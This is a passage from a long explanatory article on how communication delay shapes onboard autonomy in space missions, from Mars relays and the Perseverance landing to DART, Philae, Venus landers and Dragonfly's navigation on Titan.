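| **Total** | **20 h** | **44 h 40 min** | **8 h 30 min** | **1 h 30 min** |
| Share due to light time | 2% | 1% | 5% | 27% |

When the data reaches a team that is ready to work, waiting for contact takes up a little over half of the loop and human work takes up 40 percent. If the data arrives in the evening, the loop takes a whole sol longer because the team is off for the night. This happens regularly because a sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day. If the team keeps office hours, the rover's day starts later in the team's day each time, and the two schedules take about 36 days to line up again.

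A continuous relay cuts the time needed for a full plan to 8 hours 30 minutes, but the commands would arrive after ten at night, Mars time, when it is dark and the motors are cold. Unless the plan includes work the rover can do at night, the rover still starts the next morning.

The benefit is greater if the team divides the plan into smaller decisions. If it can choose a rock or approve a short drive within an hour, the rover can receive four decisions during a six-hour working day, or three when Mars is at its farthest. Some work that now takes several sols could fit into one, without giving the rover any new authority.

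Using the relay this way would require people on duty whenever the rover is awake, as well as free antennas on Earth. Amini and colleagues expect a growing number of small deep-space missions to compete for NASA's antennas. Even if people made decisions instantly, the loop would take at least 24 minutes at this distance, so no relay could help the vehicle that has 30 seconds to avoid a boulder.

### The Europa lander without its relay

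Designers of a proposed NASA lander for Europa considered both kinds of link. *Europa Lander Mission Concept* (Hand, Murray and Garvin, 2017) describes a version in which the spacecraft that carried the lander to Europa would stay in orbit as its relay. The relay would complete an orbit every 24 hours and be in contact with the lander for more than ten hours at a time. The lander would have a 45 kWh battery, work for at least 20 days and return 3 to 4 gigabits of data. Europa Clipper, a Jupiter orbiter already planned at the time, would be the backup relay.

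Even so, Earth would not have controlled the lander closely. *The Europa Lander Mission*, a presentation on the software such a mission would need, describes a relay that would have a view of the lander for 10 of every 24 hours and of Earth for about 8. It puts the communication cycle between Earth and the lander at about two days, although signals would need only 30 to 60 minutes to make the trip.

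In 2018, the Europa lander's designers removed the relay to make the mission cheaper and simpler, and gave the lander an antenna to communicate directly with Earth. Europa rotates once in about 85 hours, so Earth would be above the lander's horizon for roughly 42 hours and then below it for another 42.

Over 20 days, the lander would be in view of Earth for about 240 hours, compared with about 200 for the relay. People could exchange many messages with it during each long contact, though a lander's antenna sends data more slowly over that distance than a relay's would. But without the relay, the longest gap would grow from 14 hours to 42. If the lander used its battery at an even rate, each gap of that length would use about 9 percent of the charge. A survival mode would use less, but the lander would collect no samples during that time.

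The change therefore makes it more important for the lander to keep working by itself while Earth is out of sight. A decision about mass and money increased the need for onboard authority, even though the distance to Earth stayed the same. A later section covers how the lander might use that authority to choose and collect samples.

### Other ways around a gap

To close the gap at solar conjunction, a relay must be well to one side of the line between Earth and Mars. It could, for example, be on Earth's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of or behind the planet. At an average conjunction, a signal takes 21 minutes to travel directly from Mars to Earth. With the relay, it would travel 2.2 AU from Mars to the relay and another 1 AU to Earth, which would take almost 27 minutes.

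No mission has flown such a relay. It would need powerful equipment for two interplanetary links, and robots at Mars would depend on it for only a few weeks every 26 months. A crew at Mars might give planners a stronger reason to build one.

The internet on Earth relies on a continuous path between sender and receiver, which rarely exists in deep space. In store-and-forward networking, each spacecraft or station keeps a message until the next link opens, then passes it on automatically. JPL tested the method in 2008 by sending dozens of images to and from the Deep Impact spacecraft, then about 32 million km away. PACE, a NASA satellite that observes Earth, has used it routinely since 2024. The method prevents data loss and saves people from scheduling every transfer by hand, but a message still has to wait for a contact window.

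Lasers can raise the data rate. From 2023 to 2025, NASA tested a laser transmitter on Psyche, a spacecraft on its way to an asteroid. At about 390 million km from Earth, close to the greatest distance of Mars, the transmitter sent 6.25 megabits per second. At that rate, the 50-megabit set of images that takes almost seven hours to send at 2 kilobits per second would take eight seconds, plus almost 22 minutes of travel. But clouds can block the beam. A telescope aimed near the Sun also picks up glare, so lasers could make the gap at conjunction longer.

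### Robots controlled from orbit

Astronauts could also control robots on the surface from Mars orbit. From 17,000 km up, a signal and its reply take little more than a tenth of a second. A lower orbit would shorten the delay, but the astronauts would be in view of the robot for only minutes at a time unless relays extended the contact.

Astronauts on the International Space Station have tried this with robots on Earth. In 2013, three of them used K10, a rover at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, to roll out strips of film that stood in for a radio antenna. K10 avoided obstacles by itself, so the astronauts could supervise it without steering every movement. In a European test in 2019, Luca Parmitano drove a rover in the Netherlands and picked up rocks with its arm, using a control that let him feel the forces on the gripper. The signal's round trip took about 0.8 seconds, longer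 than it would from either kind of Mars orbit. In 2025, Jonny Kim commanded four robots in Germany, giving some of them whole tasks to complete.

These trials show that people can handle rocks and equipment remotely with a delay of about a second. They involved few astronauts, short sessions and prepared sites, and don't establish how much more a crew in Mars orbit would achieve than a team on Earth with a continuous relay. The crew's advantage would be greatest in work that needs a correction every few seconds, such as freeing a stuck drill. The team on Earth could still choose which rock to drill, but the crew member at the controls would have to decide when to stop pulling on a stuck drill.

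## What happens when a mission has only minutes or hours to act?

On February 18, 2021, the rover Perseverance took about seven minutes to descend from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground. Its signals took a little over 11 minutes to reach Earth, so when controllers learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes.

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes Mars landings in general as taking less time than a signal needs to travel one way between Mars and Earth. This is true for most distances between the planets. When Mars is at its closest, a reply sent the instant Earth learned of the vehicle's entry would arrive about 50 seconds before touchdown. That is still too late, because the vehicle has to find its position and choose a landing point within seconds.

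### How Perseverance chose its landing point

Jezero Crater, where scientists wanted to send Perseverance, has cliffs, rocks and dunes that could trap a rover. Earlier landers could not have steered around them. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, compared pictures taken on the way down to estimate how fast they were drifting sideways, but they could not determine their position. Perseverance found its position with terrain-relative navigation, which matches sensor readings of the ground with stored images or maps.

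People did much of the work for the Mars 2020 landing before launch. They used pictures from orbit to find hazards or infer where they were likely (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022, *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*), and the rover carried the results as a hazard map. It also carried two maps of the ground itself. According to JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation*, engineers made these from images with a resolution of about 30 cm per pixel, which they reduced to 12 meters per pixel for a coarse search and 6 meters for a fine one.

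Navigators on Earth estimated the spacecraft's position just before it entered the atmosphere. By the time it was descending by parachute a few kilometers above the ground, that estimate could be off by as much as 3,200 meters, according to *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024). The vision system then switched on at a height of about 3,960 meters and finished its work in 25 seconds, according to JPL's *A Neil Armstrong for Mars*.

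The software first used the vehicle's height and tilt to convert each picture into a view from straight above, at the same scale as the map. It then looked for 15 landmarks across three pictures. For each one, it searched a square of the coarse map about 12 km (1,024 pixels) wide to allow for the large initial error. Once it had a rough position, it matched up to 150 smaller landmarks in each picture, searching only about 600 meters of the fine map for each. It combined these matches with measurements of the vehicle's motion to fix the vehicle's position to within 40 meters.

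A separate program compared this position with the hazard map. It ruled out places the vehicle could not reach with its fuel and picked the safest of the rest. The vehicle dropped its parachute, flew there on rockets and lowered the rover to the ground.

Perseverance landed 5 meters from the chosen point, within the required 60 meters. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* (Chen, Casoliva and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers had predicted 33 meters shortly before landing. One landing can't show how often the system would do so well. The errors in the map, the position estimate and the final flight all had to be small at once.

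The 5-meter figure also measures only how accurately the vehicle flew to its target. The target's safety depended on the hazard map, because the software did not look for boulders during the descent and would not have detected a dangerous rock that people had missed. China's Tianwen-1 lander, which reached Mars three months later, hovered about 100 meters up and scanned the ground for obstacles.

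JPL's *Tricky Terrain* reports that engineers tested the system on Earth before relying on it, including on a small rocket that took off and landed vertically and changed course in flight. They also limited the damage a failure could do, since the spacecraft could still land without the system, according to slides from JPL (2021). If the matching had failed, Perseverance would have come down much as Curiosity did in 2012, without steering around hazards, and its safety would have depended on where it happened to land.

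### Steering into a comet and an asteroid

Two NASA missions had to hit their targets, so they could not slow down for a closer look. Deep Impact released an impactor into the path of comet Tempel 1 in 2005 so scientists could study the material thrown up by the impact. DART struck the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022 to test whether a collision could change an asteroid's orbit.

| | Deep Impact's impactor | DART |
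|---|---|---|
| Size of target | about 7 km | about 150 m |
| Speed at impact | 10 km/s | 6.1 km/s |
| One-way light time | 7.4 min | 38 s |
| Onboard navigation takes over | 2 h before impact | 4 h 5 min before impact |
| Target first detected on board | in view from the start | 73 min before impact |
| Steering towards target | burns 90, 35 and 12.5 min before impact | from 50 to 2.5 min before impact |
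| Result | hit the sunlit side | hit 25 m from the center |

The mission team aimed Deep Impact's impactor before releasing it. Their last course correction came 30 hours before impact and used tracking data that ended 11 hours before the correction, according to Wissler, Rocca and Kubitschek in *Deep Impact Comet Encounter*. At a meeting the same day, the team chose among three sets of camera exposures, in case the comet was brighter or darker than expected.

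In its last two hours, Deep Impact's impactor took a navigation picture every 15 seconds. Its software found the comet's center of brightness, updated its estimate of the impactor's path every minute and calculated where the impactor would pass without another burn. Each burn corrected the predicted miss. At the first burn, the comet was 60,000 km away and about 12 pixels wide (Kubitschek 2005, *Impactor Spacecraft Encounter Sequence Design for the Deep Impact Mission*). For the final burn, the software stopped aiming at the center of brightness and chose a sunlit spot that the mother ship could see as it flew past.

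According to a NASA image caption, the impactor would have missed the comet with no course-correction burns or with only the first. The second burn put it on course to hit.

People on Earth could not have controlled the last of these burns, and probably not the others either. A signal and its answer took about 15 minutes. The software based the last burn on pictures from 16 minutes before impact, only three and a half minutes before the burn, so even an instant answer from Earth would have come too late. For the earlier burns, people would probably have worked too slowly, since their own last correction had taken 11 hours. The navigation pictures began two hours before impact, which would have left people about 15 minutes to study them and write the commands for the first burn. After that burn, they would have had about 40 minutes to do the same for the second.

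Light time mattered even less for DART. A signal's round trip took about 76 seconds, so people could in principle have exchanged more than 50 messages with the spacecraft between its first detection of Dimorphos and the end of its steering. Yet NASA writes that scientists knew from the start that the mission would need an autonomous component.

Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, and was too faint and too close to it for DART's camera to pick out until late in the approach. Navigators on Earth guided the spacecraft towards the pair using pictures taken every five hours over the last month. Daly, Ernst and colleagues (2023) describe the final hours in *Successful kinetic impact into an asteroid for planetary defence*. The onboard system, SMART Nav, was to head for Didymos until it could reliably detect the smaller asteroid, then change targets. It needed no burn until it had locked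 on to Dimorphos, and the spacecraft's thrusters then fired for almost 29 minutes in total.

Steering later would have taken more fuel. To move the point of impact by 100 meters, a spacecraft has to change its sideways speed by about 3 cm per second with 50 minutes left, but by 67 cm per second with two and a half minutes left.

Nobody knew beforehand what Dimorphos looked like. The DART team simulated the approach many times under different conditions, tested parts of the software on the spacecraft in flight and corrected the simulation after each test (Chen, Jensenius and Ericksen, *NASA's DART SMART Nav*, 2023). On the night of the impact, SpaceNews reported that the spacecraft had hit 17 meters from the asteroid's center. Daly and colleagues later put the distance at 25 meters, still well inside the edge of an asteroid about 150 meters across.

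Like Deep Impact's software, SMART Nav could make choices only within narrow limits. It could tell two asteroids apart and decide when to fire the thrusters, but it could not choose to target Didymos instead.

### Philae's 64 hours

Europe's Philae lander travelled to comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko aboard the Rosetta orbiter, which also relayed its communications, and landed on November 12, 2014. Its main battery held about 1,300 watt-hours, enough for roughly 60 hours of work. Solar panels were supposed to take over afterwards.

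The comet's gravity is so weak that Philae needed help to stay on the surface. At touchdown, a small thruster was supposed to push it down while two harpoons anchored it. The thruster's gas tank had failed to open properly the night before, but the team decided to go ahead. The touchdown signal came at 15:34 universal time and triggered all the prepared responses, but the thruster gave no push and neither harpoon fired, according to Ulamec, Fantinati and colleagues (2015) in *Rosetta Lander*. Philae bounced and drifted above the comet for about two hours, touched the surface three more times and came to rest on its side in the shade, about a kilometer from its target.

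Earth was 28.5 light-minutes away, so these responses had to be automatic. The harpoons did not fire because the equipment failed, and better judgment on board could not have changed that.

The touchdown signal also started the first block of stored science activities, which continued while Philae was off the surface. The first panorama was blurred because the lander was still moving. By luck, the magnetometer collected valuable readings during the bounce, and two gas analyzers sampled material that the first touchdown had thrown up.

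The team made the later blocks wait for a command from Earth because it didn't want Philae to drill or turn its body before knowing how the lander was standing. Rosetta came into view roughly every 13 or 14 hours, and each contact became a deadline for a new decision.

During the first of these contacts, on the morning of November 13, the team replaced drilling with another panorama and a "safe block", a two-hour set of measurements that used little power and moved nothing. Planners had prepared and tested the block for such a case (Moussi, Fronton and colleagues, 2016, *The Philae Lander*). Philae was to run it four times to keep the instruments working while people studied the pictures.

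Philae's team found that the solar panels were in sunlight for only about an hour and a half of each 12.4-hour rotation. The panels produced 2.9 watt-hours in that time, so over 60 hours they would have added about 1 percent to the battery, too little for a second phase of work. The team therefore accepted risks it had refused the day before. That evening it commanded Philae to deploy two instruments and hammer a probe into the ground. The next morning it used the drill to try to collect a sample, although there was only enough energy to run one of the two gas analyzers. The team chose the analyzer with the shorter experiment, but the drill delivered no sample. During the last contact, Philae turned its largest solar panel towards the Sun to improve its chance of waking later. The battery ran out shortly after midnight on November 15, about 64 hours after the lander had left Rosetta.

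All ten instruments had operated at least once. Moussi and colleagues stress that the team improvised almost nothing. It deleted or shortened activities, or inserted others it had already tested.

Philae shows that people on Earth can still make decisions for a short-lived mission. The lander operated for less than three days, yet people made four rounds of decisions that shaped its work. This was possible because the lander was stable once it stopped bouncing, and because it operated for several times as long as each round of decisions took. The signal's 57-minute round trip took up only about 7 percent of the interval between contacts.

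More onboard authority could have helped Philae at some points. Software that recognized the bounce could have postponed the panorama, and an onboard planner could have used the hours on standby between the last two contacts, though the lander was also saving energy then. But to decide whether to risk drilling, the software would have had to rank the mission's goals, because the choice depended on how much the scientists valued a sample compared with safer measurements, as well as on evidence from several instruments.

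### Fixed timelines at Venus and Titan

The surface of Venus is about 465 °C, and the air pressure there is about 90 times that at sea level on Earth. A lander starts to heat up on the way down and cannot get rid of the heat. The Soviet engineers who built the Venera landers put the electronics in an insulated pressure vessel and chilled it before entry to delay overheating.

In 1970, Venera 7 transmitted from the surface of Venus for 23 minutes. Venera 9 sent the first pictures from the surface of another planet in 1975 and was heard for 53 minutes, until the orbiter relaying its signal moved out of range. Venera 13 holds the record, having worked for 127 minutes in 1982, although its designers had planned for 32.

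Venera 13 carried out a prepared program. It detached from its parachute high in the atmosphere and fell the rest of the way, slowed by the dense air. After landing, it ejected its camera covers, photographed its surroundings in color and drilled into the ground for a sample. It then moved the sample through an airlock to an instrument that measured its composition. The drill could reach only one spot, so there was no decision to make on board about where to drill.

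Such programs could go wrong when a trigger misfired. In 1985, a jolt in the atmosphere started the Vega 1 lander's surface program while the lander was still nearly 20 km up, and its drill ran in mid-air. Venera 14's soil-testing arm came down on a camera cover the lander had ejected and measured that instead of the ground. Software that recognized the cover would have helped only if the arm could have reached another spot.

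The case for a fixed timeline was even stronger at Titan. The European probe Huygens left NASA's Cassini spacecraft in December 2004 and coasted for three weeks with little running except the timers that would wake it. On January 14, 2005, its accelerometers detected that the atmosphere was slowing it and started the parachute sequence. After 15 minutes, Huygens replaced its main parachute with a smaller one so that it would reach the ground before its batteries ran out. The descent took almost two and a half hours, and a signal to Earth and back would have taken about two and a quarter. Even an instant reply to the first news of entry would have reached the probe only minutes before it landed.

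Huygens worked throughout the descent and then sent data from the surface for 72 minutes, until Cassini passed below the horizon. The worst loss was about half the pictures, which disappeared because nobody had included the command to switch on one of Cassini's two receivers for the probe. Most other measurements survived because Huygens had sent them on both channels.

The timeline suited Huygens because the parachutes and the atmosphere determined its path, and any landing place was acceptable. Dragonfly will need to fly under its own power and find a safe place to land.

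### A descent of one hour, or a few hours on the ground

NASA's planned DAVINCI probe would again avoid the need for decisions on the surface. It is to fall through the atmosphere of Venus for about an hour, sampling the gases and photographing the highlands of Alpha Regio once it is below the clouds. A carrier spacecraft would relay its data to Earth. The probe might keep working for 17 or 18 minutes after it reaches the surface, but the mission does not depend on this because its designers have planned all the essential measurements for the descent. During that time the probe should fall at a fairly predictable rate, so most of the work can follow a schedule based on time and height.

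Other mission concepts would spend a few hours on the surface, and for them the choice of rock might matter. Amini and colleagues argue that Venus lander proposals, which have lost in several NASA competitions over two decades, would become more competitive if onboard software analyzed data, replanned activities and recovered from faults. The paper advocates more autonomy, but it does not show that the proposals lost because they lacked such software.

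A hypothetical Venus lander can survive for three hours and reach several rocks with its drill. Surveying the rocks takes 20 minutes, and drilling and analyzing one sample takes an hour. If scientists on Earth choose the rock, the lander needs 10 minutes to transmit the survey, the signal takes 8 minutes each way, and the scientists need half an hour to decide. The lander finishes its first sample after 136 minutes and has no time for another. If onboard software chose each rock in five minutes, the lander would finish two samples in 150 minutes.

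The second sample is worth having if the software chooses about as well as the scientists, but not if it picks two ordinary rocks and misses the important one they would have found. Alternatively, the lander could drill the nearest rock while the scientists studied the survey and chose the next one. It would then finish both samples after 140 minutes, provided it could transmit while drilling and the scientists took no more than their half hour.

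### Electronics that survive the heat

The alternative is to make the lander last longer. Ordinary silicon chips fail far below the temperature of Venus, but silicon carbide circuits can work at high temperatures without cooling. In 2016, engineers at NASA's Glenn Research Center reported that simple silicon carbide circuits had worked for almost 22 days in a chamber that reproduced the heat, pressure and gases at the surface of Venus. A later test lasted 60 days.

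These circuits are too simple to run an onboard planner or a camera that recognizes rocks. The chips in the 60-day test had fewer than 200 transistors each, while Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300. NASA has used the technology to design LLISSE, a small station that would measure temperature, pressure, wind, light and a few gases for about 60 days. It would transmit for a couple of minutes about every eight hours, on a schedule fixed before launch.

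Over 60 days, that adds up to about six hours of transmission. At an illustrative 200 bits per second, the station would return a little over 4 megabits, less than a tenth of the 50-megabit image set in the first section's example. A lander that operated for two hours could send far more, including pictures and data on a rock's composition.

Answering some questions depends more on how long a mission can observe than on how much data it collects. Venus takes about 117 Earth days to go from one sunrise to the next, so a station that worked for 60 could follow the weather from day into night. A lander that lasts two hours could record only a brief part of that change. If Venus had one detectable quake every ten days, the lander would have less than a 1 percent chance of recording one. A station with a seismometer would record about six in 60 days, and engineers have studied such stations.

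Neither a long-lived weather station nor a lander built to examine rocks could do the other's job well. A joint American and Russian study of Venera-D, a proposed lander that would survive two to three hours on the surface, considered attaching a station like LLISSE to it. The lander would drill and take photographs before it overheated, and the station would keep measuring beside it for weeks.

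## What will Dragonfly decide for itself on Titan?

Dragonfly is a rotorcraft the size of a small car that will fly from site to site on Titan, drill into the ground and analyze the samples. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland is building it for NASA at a cost of $3.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA’s nuclear Dragonfly copter to search for signs of life on Titan* (2026). NASA plans to launch it in July 2028 and expects it to arrive in late 2034.

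Titan is a good place to fly because its air is more than four times as dense as Earth's and its gravity is about a seventh as strong. Sunlight there is too weak to power a spacecraft this size, so Dragonfly carries a nuclear generator that turns the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity. Because the generator doesn't produce enough power for flight, it slowly charges a battery while Dragonfly is on the ground, and the battery drives the eight rotors.

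In *EDL Concept of Operations for the Dragonfly Rotorcraft Mission to Titan*, Wright, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect Dragonfly to fly once every one or two Titan days. A Titan day lasts about 16 Earth days, so Dragonfly would make roughly 35 to 75 flights in a little more than three years.

A typical Dragonfly flight should last about 30 minutes, while a signal takes between 67 and 92 minutes to reach Earth. News of a takeoff will therefore reach Earth more than half an hour after Dragonfly has landed. A reply would reach Dragonfly at least an hour and 40 minutes after the landing.

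A pilot on Earth would also be unable to watch the flight. No orbiter at Saturn can relay signals, so Dragonfly communicates directly with Earth, and in flight it sends only simple tones through a small antenna. Each tone stands for an event on a prepared list, such as the end of a descent. On the way to the surface, each tone lasts about a minute so that antennas on Earth can detect it. On the first flight, the team may switch the tones off to save energy.

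Dragonfly will need to make these decisions itself only while flying, which will take up about 0.1 percent of its time on Titan. It will spend the rest on the ground, where it can usually wait for instructions from Earth.

### What the sensors measure

Dragonfly has to work out where it is on Titan from its own motion. Perseverance found its position above Mars by matching pictures with a map made from orbit, but Titan has no such map. The Cassini spacecraft's radar images show features a few hundred meters across, which is far too coarse to guide a landing. Titan also has no navigation satellites and no useful magnetic field, and its haze hides the stars. *Preliminary Design of the Dragonfly Navigation Filter* (Schilling, McGee and colleagues, 2023) describes the sensors Dragonfly will use to track its motion.

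| Sensor | What it measures | Measurements per second | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inertial units | changes in speed and orientation | 200 | small errors add up |
| Two pressure sensors | air pressure, which falls with height | 10 | height depends on a model of the air |
| Lidar | distance to the ground, by laser | 5–10 | dust near the ground |
| Navigation camera | movement of the ground between pictures | 1 | needs visible texture |

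The inertial units work anywhere, but their errors grow quickly. If an accelerometer reads too high by 40 millionths of Earth's gravity, the typical error in the 2023 simulations, the position calculated from its readings will be off by 70 cm after one minute and by about 640 meters after 30 minutes.

The pressure sensors give the height. With *P*₀ as the pressure at take-off, the pressure at a height *h* is

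*P* = *P*₀ × e^(−*h*/*H*)

where *H*, the scale height, describes how quickly the air thins out. After one or two Titan days of measurements on the ground, Schilling and colleagues expect to know the pressure gradient to within 2.5 percent. This would put the height off by up to 10 meters at the normal cruising height of 400 meters.

The lidar measures the distance to the ground in five slightly different directions, which also reveals the slope. To find how far Dragonfly has moved sideways, the software can measure how many pixels the ground has shifted between two camera pictures and multiply this shift by the distance to the ground.

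Witte, Jenkins and colleagues (2022) explain in *Preliminary Flight Testing of Dragonfly’s Electro-Optical Terrain Sensing Function* how the software matches two pictures. It first redraws the new picture as it would look from where the camera took the old one. It then compares the patterns of light and dark at every possible shift at once and scores how well each shift fits. On a plot of these scores, the highest peak marks the best fit. If the second-highest peak is more than 60 percent as high, the software discards the match as ambiguous.

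Dragonfly also needs to know which way is north. Before a flight, it stands still for about an hour while its gyroscopes sense Titan's rotation. The method also works on Earth, but it takes about 16 times as long on Titan, which turns by less than one degree an hour. In 500 simulated cases, an hour of sensing reduced the heading error to less than one degree. An error of one degree puts the vehicle 52 meters to one side of its course after 3 km of flight.

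### How the navigation filter combines the measurements

Dragonfly's software combines the measurements in an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that weights each source of information by its uncertainty. For a single quantity, it works like this:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the variance of the prediction (its typical error squared) and *R* is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the inertial units give Dragonfly's distance from its starting point as 100 meters, with a typical error of 3 meters, and the camera gives it as 104 meters, with a typical error of 1 meter. *K* is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9, so the new estimate is 103.6 meters. Its typical error is about 95 cm, slightly smaller than the camera's alone.

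Dragonfly's filter does this for 47 quantities at once:

**x** = **x**⁻ + **K** (**z** − h(**x**⁻))

**K** = **P** **H**ᵀ (**H** **P** **H**ᵀ + **R**)⁻¹

The list **x** holds the estimates, **x**⁻ the predictions and **z** the measurements. The function h gives the sensor readings expected if the predictions are right, and **H** describes how much each reading changes when a quantity changes. The filter is called "extended" because it handles curved relations, such as the one between pressure and height, by treating each as a straight line near the current estimate.

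The 47 quantities include position, speed, orientation, the slope of the ground and sensor errors. **P** is now a table that also records which errors tend to occur together. If the camera shows that Dragonfly has drifted to the left, the filter corrects its estimates of the position and of the accelerometer error that probably caused the drift, so the next prediction is better.

The software updates its prediction from the inertial units 100 times a second and corrects it 10 times a second. A camera result arrives about 0.9 seconds after the picture is taken, by which time Dragonfly may have moved 9 meters. The software therefore stores its estimate of where Dragonfly was when the picture was taken and applies the correction to that estimate.

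### Breadcrumbs

Comparing each picture with a recent one slows the growth of the position error but cannot stop it, because every comparison is slightly off and Dragonfly cannot detect earlier errors from the next picture. To limit the error, Dragonfly stores some pictures along the way, which the engineers call breadcrumbs. It saves a new one whenever it has moved far enough, relative to its height, since the last. With each picture it stores its estimated position, height and orientation, and how uncertain the position is.

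When Dragonfly turns back, it matches new pictures with these older ones. If its position estimate was 5 meters off when it saved a breadcrumb and is 40 meters off when it returns to the same place, a good match brings the error back to about 5 meters. Hardly any error remains near the take-off point, where it saved the first breadcrumbs.

Neighboring breadcrumbs share the same errors. If ten in a row are all 30 meters too far east, matching all ten makes the position no more accurate than matching one. A filter that treated their errors as independent would estimate the position error at about 9 meters when it was still 30, and would then give too little weight to later measurements that could correct it.

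The textbook solution keeps every stored position in the filter and updates all of them together, which is too much work for Dragonfly's processor. The 2023 design keeps only two breadcrumbs in the filter, one from the current flight and one from an earlier flight. When it loads a new one, it restores the link between the two errors along each axis from the formula

covariance = (*a* + *b* − *c*) / 2

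where *a* is the variance of the vehicle's position, *b* that of the breadcrumb's and *c* that of the distance between them. If both positions are uncertain by 30 meters but the distance between them only by 5, the covariance is (900 + 900 − 25) / 2 = 887.5, so the two errors are almost 99 percent shared. Schilling and colleagues call the procedure an approximation that has performed well.

Simulated flights tested Dragonfly's navigation over terrain based on the Namib Desert, using computer-generated camera pictures. After Dragonfly matched one or more pictures from an earlier flight, its position error relative to the landing site fell below 5 meters. Its estimated position on a map of Titan could still be off by much more, but that doesn't matter for landing beside a spot it has already photographed.

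### Scouting a site before landing there

The flight plans use this ability to retrace a path. On a scout flight, Dragonfly flies to a possible new site, inspects it from the air and returns to where it took off. On the next flight, called a leapfrog, it passes over that site, inspects another one farther on, and turns back to land at the first site.

After its arrival, Dragonfly doesn't have to land anywhere it hasn't inspected on an earlier flight. Between that flight and the one that lands there, people on Earth have at least two weeks to study the pictures and lidar measurements. They can rule out a site without having to answer while Dragonfly is in the air.

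This caution makes Dragonfly fly farther. If the sites are 2 km apart, a leapfrog flight covers 4 km on the way out and 2 km on the way back, but moves Dragonfly only 2 km forward. The extra 4 km, used to inspect ground and return, takes about seven minutes at 10 meters per second. That is probably worthwhile for a vehicle that nobody can repair.

### How lidar measurements become a safe site

To inspect the ground, Dragonfly flies level at about 110 meters and switches its lidar to a mode that takes 120,000 measurements a second. From that height, the laser sweeps a strip about 29 meters wide. At 10 meters per second, this would give some 400 measurements per square meter.

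The software turns the measurements into a three-dimensional map and checks it for hazards, which are rocks more than 25 cm high and slopes steeper than 10 degrees. A common way to find both is to fit a flat plane to a patch of the map. The tilt of the plane is the slope, and anything that rises above it is a rock or a ripple. If a patch 20 meters across rises by 2.5 meters from one side to the other, its slope is 7 degrees, which is within the limit, but a rise of 4 meters makes the slope 11 degrees, which is too steep.

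A safe site must have a radius of at least 10 meters, so only one fits across the strip. It can contain some rocks and slopes. Wright and colleagues explain that the software uses these hazards to rank sites by the relative probability of a safe touchdown. A site must also appear in a stored camera image, or Dragonfly could not find its way back to it.

People set all these limits in advance. The software has choice within them, and what it chooses is a patch of ground.

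### The first flight

On arrival, Dragonfly has to find a landing site and land there on the same flight, because it has no scouted site to return to. No one on Earth will have seen the ground in detail by then.

Until then, its descent resembles that of Huygens. A heat shield and two parachutes slow it over more than two hours, and the software works through about 350 events, mostly triggered by timers, pressure and acceleration. Safe mode is off throughout. Near the end, the heat shield drops away, a mechanism lowers Dragonfly by a meter to expose its rotors, and the rotors stop it from spinning under the parachute.

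At a height of about 900 meters, Dragonfly separates from its protective shell and falls for a few seconds. It then rolls to one side to escape the turbulent air its own rotors have stirred up, which takes 18 to 24 seconds. Once it has control, it turns north and descends to 110 meters to begin its search. The dunes run roughly east to west, so flying north takes it over both the dunes and the flatter ground between them, which should shorten the search.

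Once Dragonfly finds a safe site, it turns around, flies back over the site and confirms its position with the pictures it has just taken. It descends steeply to 20 meters and then straight down at 0.4 meters per second. Below 20 meters it stops using the camera and the lidar, because the rotors may stir up dust. It flies the last 5 meters on its inertial units alone, already committed to landing.

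Dragonfly will take about 50 seconds to descend the last 20 meters. If the software's estimate of which way is down were wrong by 0.2 degrees, the most that Schilling and colleagues expect, Dragonfly would drift about 6 meters and touch down moving sideways at 24 cm per second. A landing site with a radius of 10 meters is large enough to allow for this drift.

Wright and colleagues expect the flight to last 20 to 40 minutes, depending on the battery, the weather and how long the search takes. Dragonfly must land with more than half its charge left because it needs energy to start work on the surface and contact Earth. If it found no site that met every limit, it could use the ranking to choose the best one available.

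### When something goes wrong in the air

In flight, Dragonfly can continue, return to a known site or land at once, but it cannot switch itself off and wait for help. A program called the Flight Mode Manager carries out the flight plan and responds to problems. The table lists questions in an order that would suit these flight plans. The list is inferred from the plans and is not the mission's actual set of rules.

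| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Can Dragonfly still control its flight? | Land at once, wherever it is |
| Can it still find its way to a known site? | Search for safe ground with the lidar and land |
| Does it have enough charge for the rest of the plan? | Go to the best known site within reach, or search and land if there is none |
| Could it survive another failure of the same kind? | Go to the nearest known site |

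If every answer is yes, it continues.

Suppose Dragonfly has taken off from site A on a leapfrog flight. Site B, which it has already scouted, is 2 km from A, and the new site C is 4 km from A. Halfway between B and C, a battery fault leaves it enough charge to fly 1.5 km and land. Both sites are within reach, but it has inspected only B, so it should go back. If the same fault occurs when it is already over C, B is too far away, so it has to search for safe ground near C with its lidar, as it did on the first flight.

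Dragonfly has spares for some failures. The software compares the two inertial units to detect a bad sensor, but it flies with only one of them at a time. The filter keeps estimating the errors of the other so that the backup is ready to take over in mid-flight. Going by the last question in the table, Dragonfly should break off its inspection after such a switch and go to the nearest known site, because a second failure would leave it with no inertial unit.

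Landing early is Dragonfly's nearest equivalent to safe mode. The few minutes it takes to reach the ground are the dangerous part. Once Dragonfly stands upright on firm ground, its generator recharges the battery, and people on Earth can take as long as they need to decide what to do next.

### What the tests have covered

APL has practiced with two half-scale drones that carry sensors and software similar to Dragonfly's. They made more than 100 flights in about a year, according to Boucher's *Titan bound Dragonfly rotorcraft concept undergoes flight tests*. In May 2022, the Dragonfly software alone controlled one of them on four flights over the Imperial Sand Dunes in California.

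| Flight | Distance flown | Distance from landing target |
|---|---|---|
| Medium scout | 1,223 m | 2.1 m |
| Medium leapfrog | 1,428 m | 2.2 m |
| Long leapfrog | 1,705 m | 11.8 m |
| Long scout | 2,454 m | 6.0 m |

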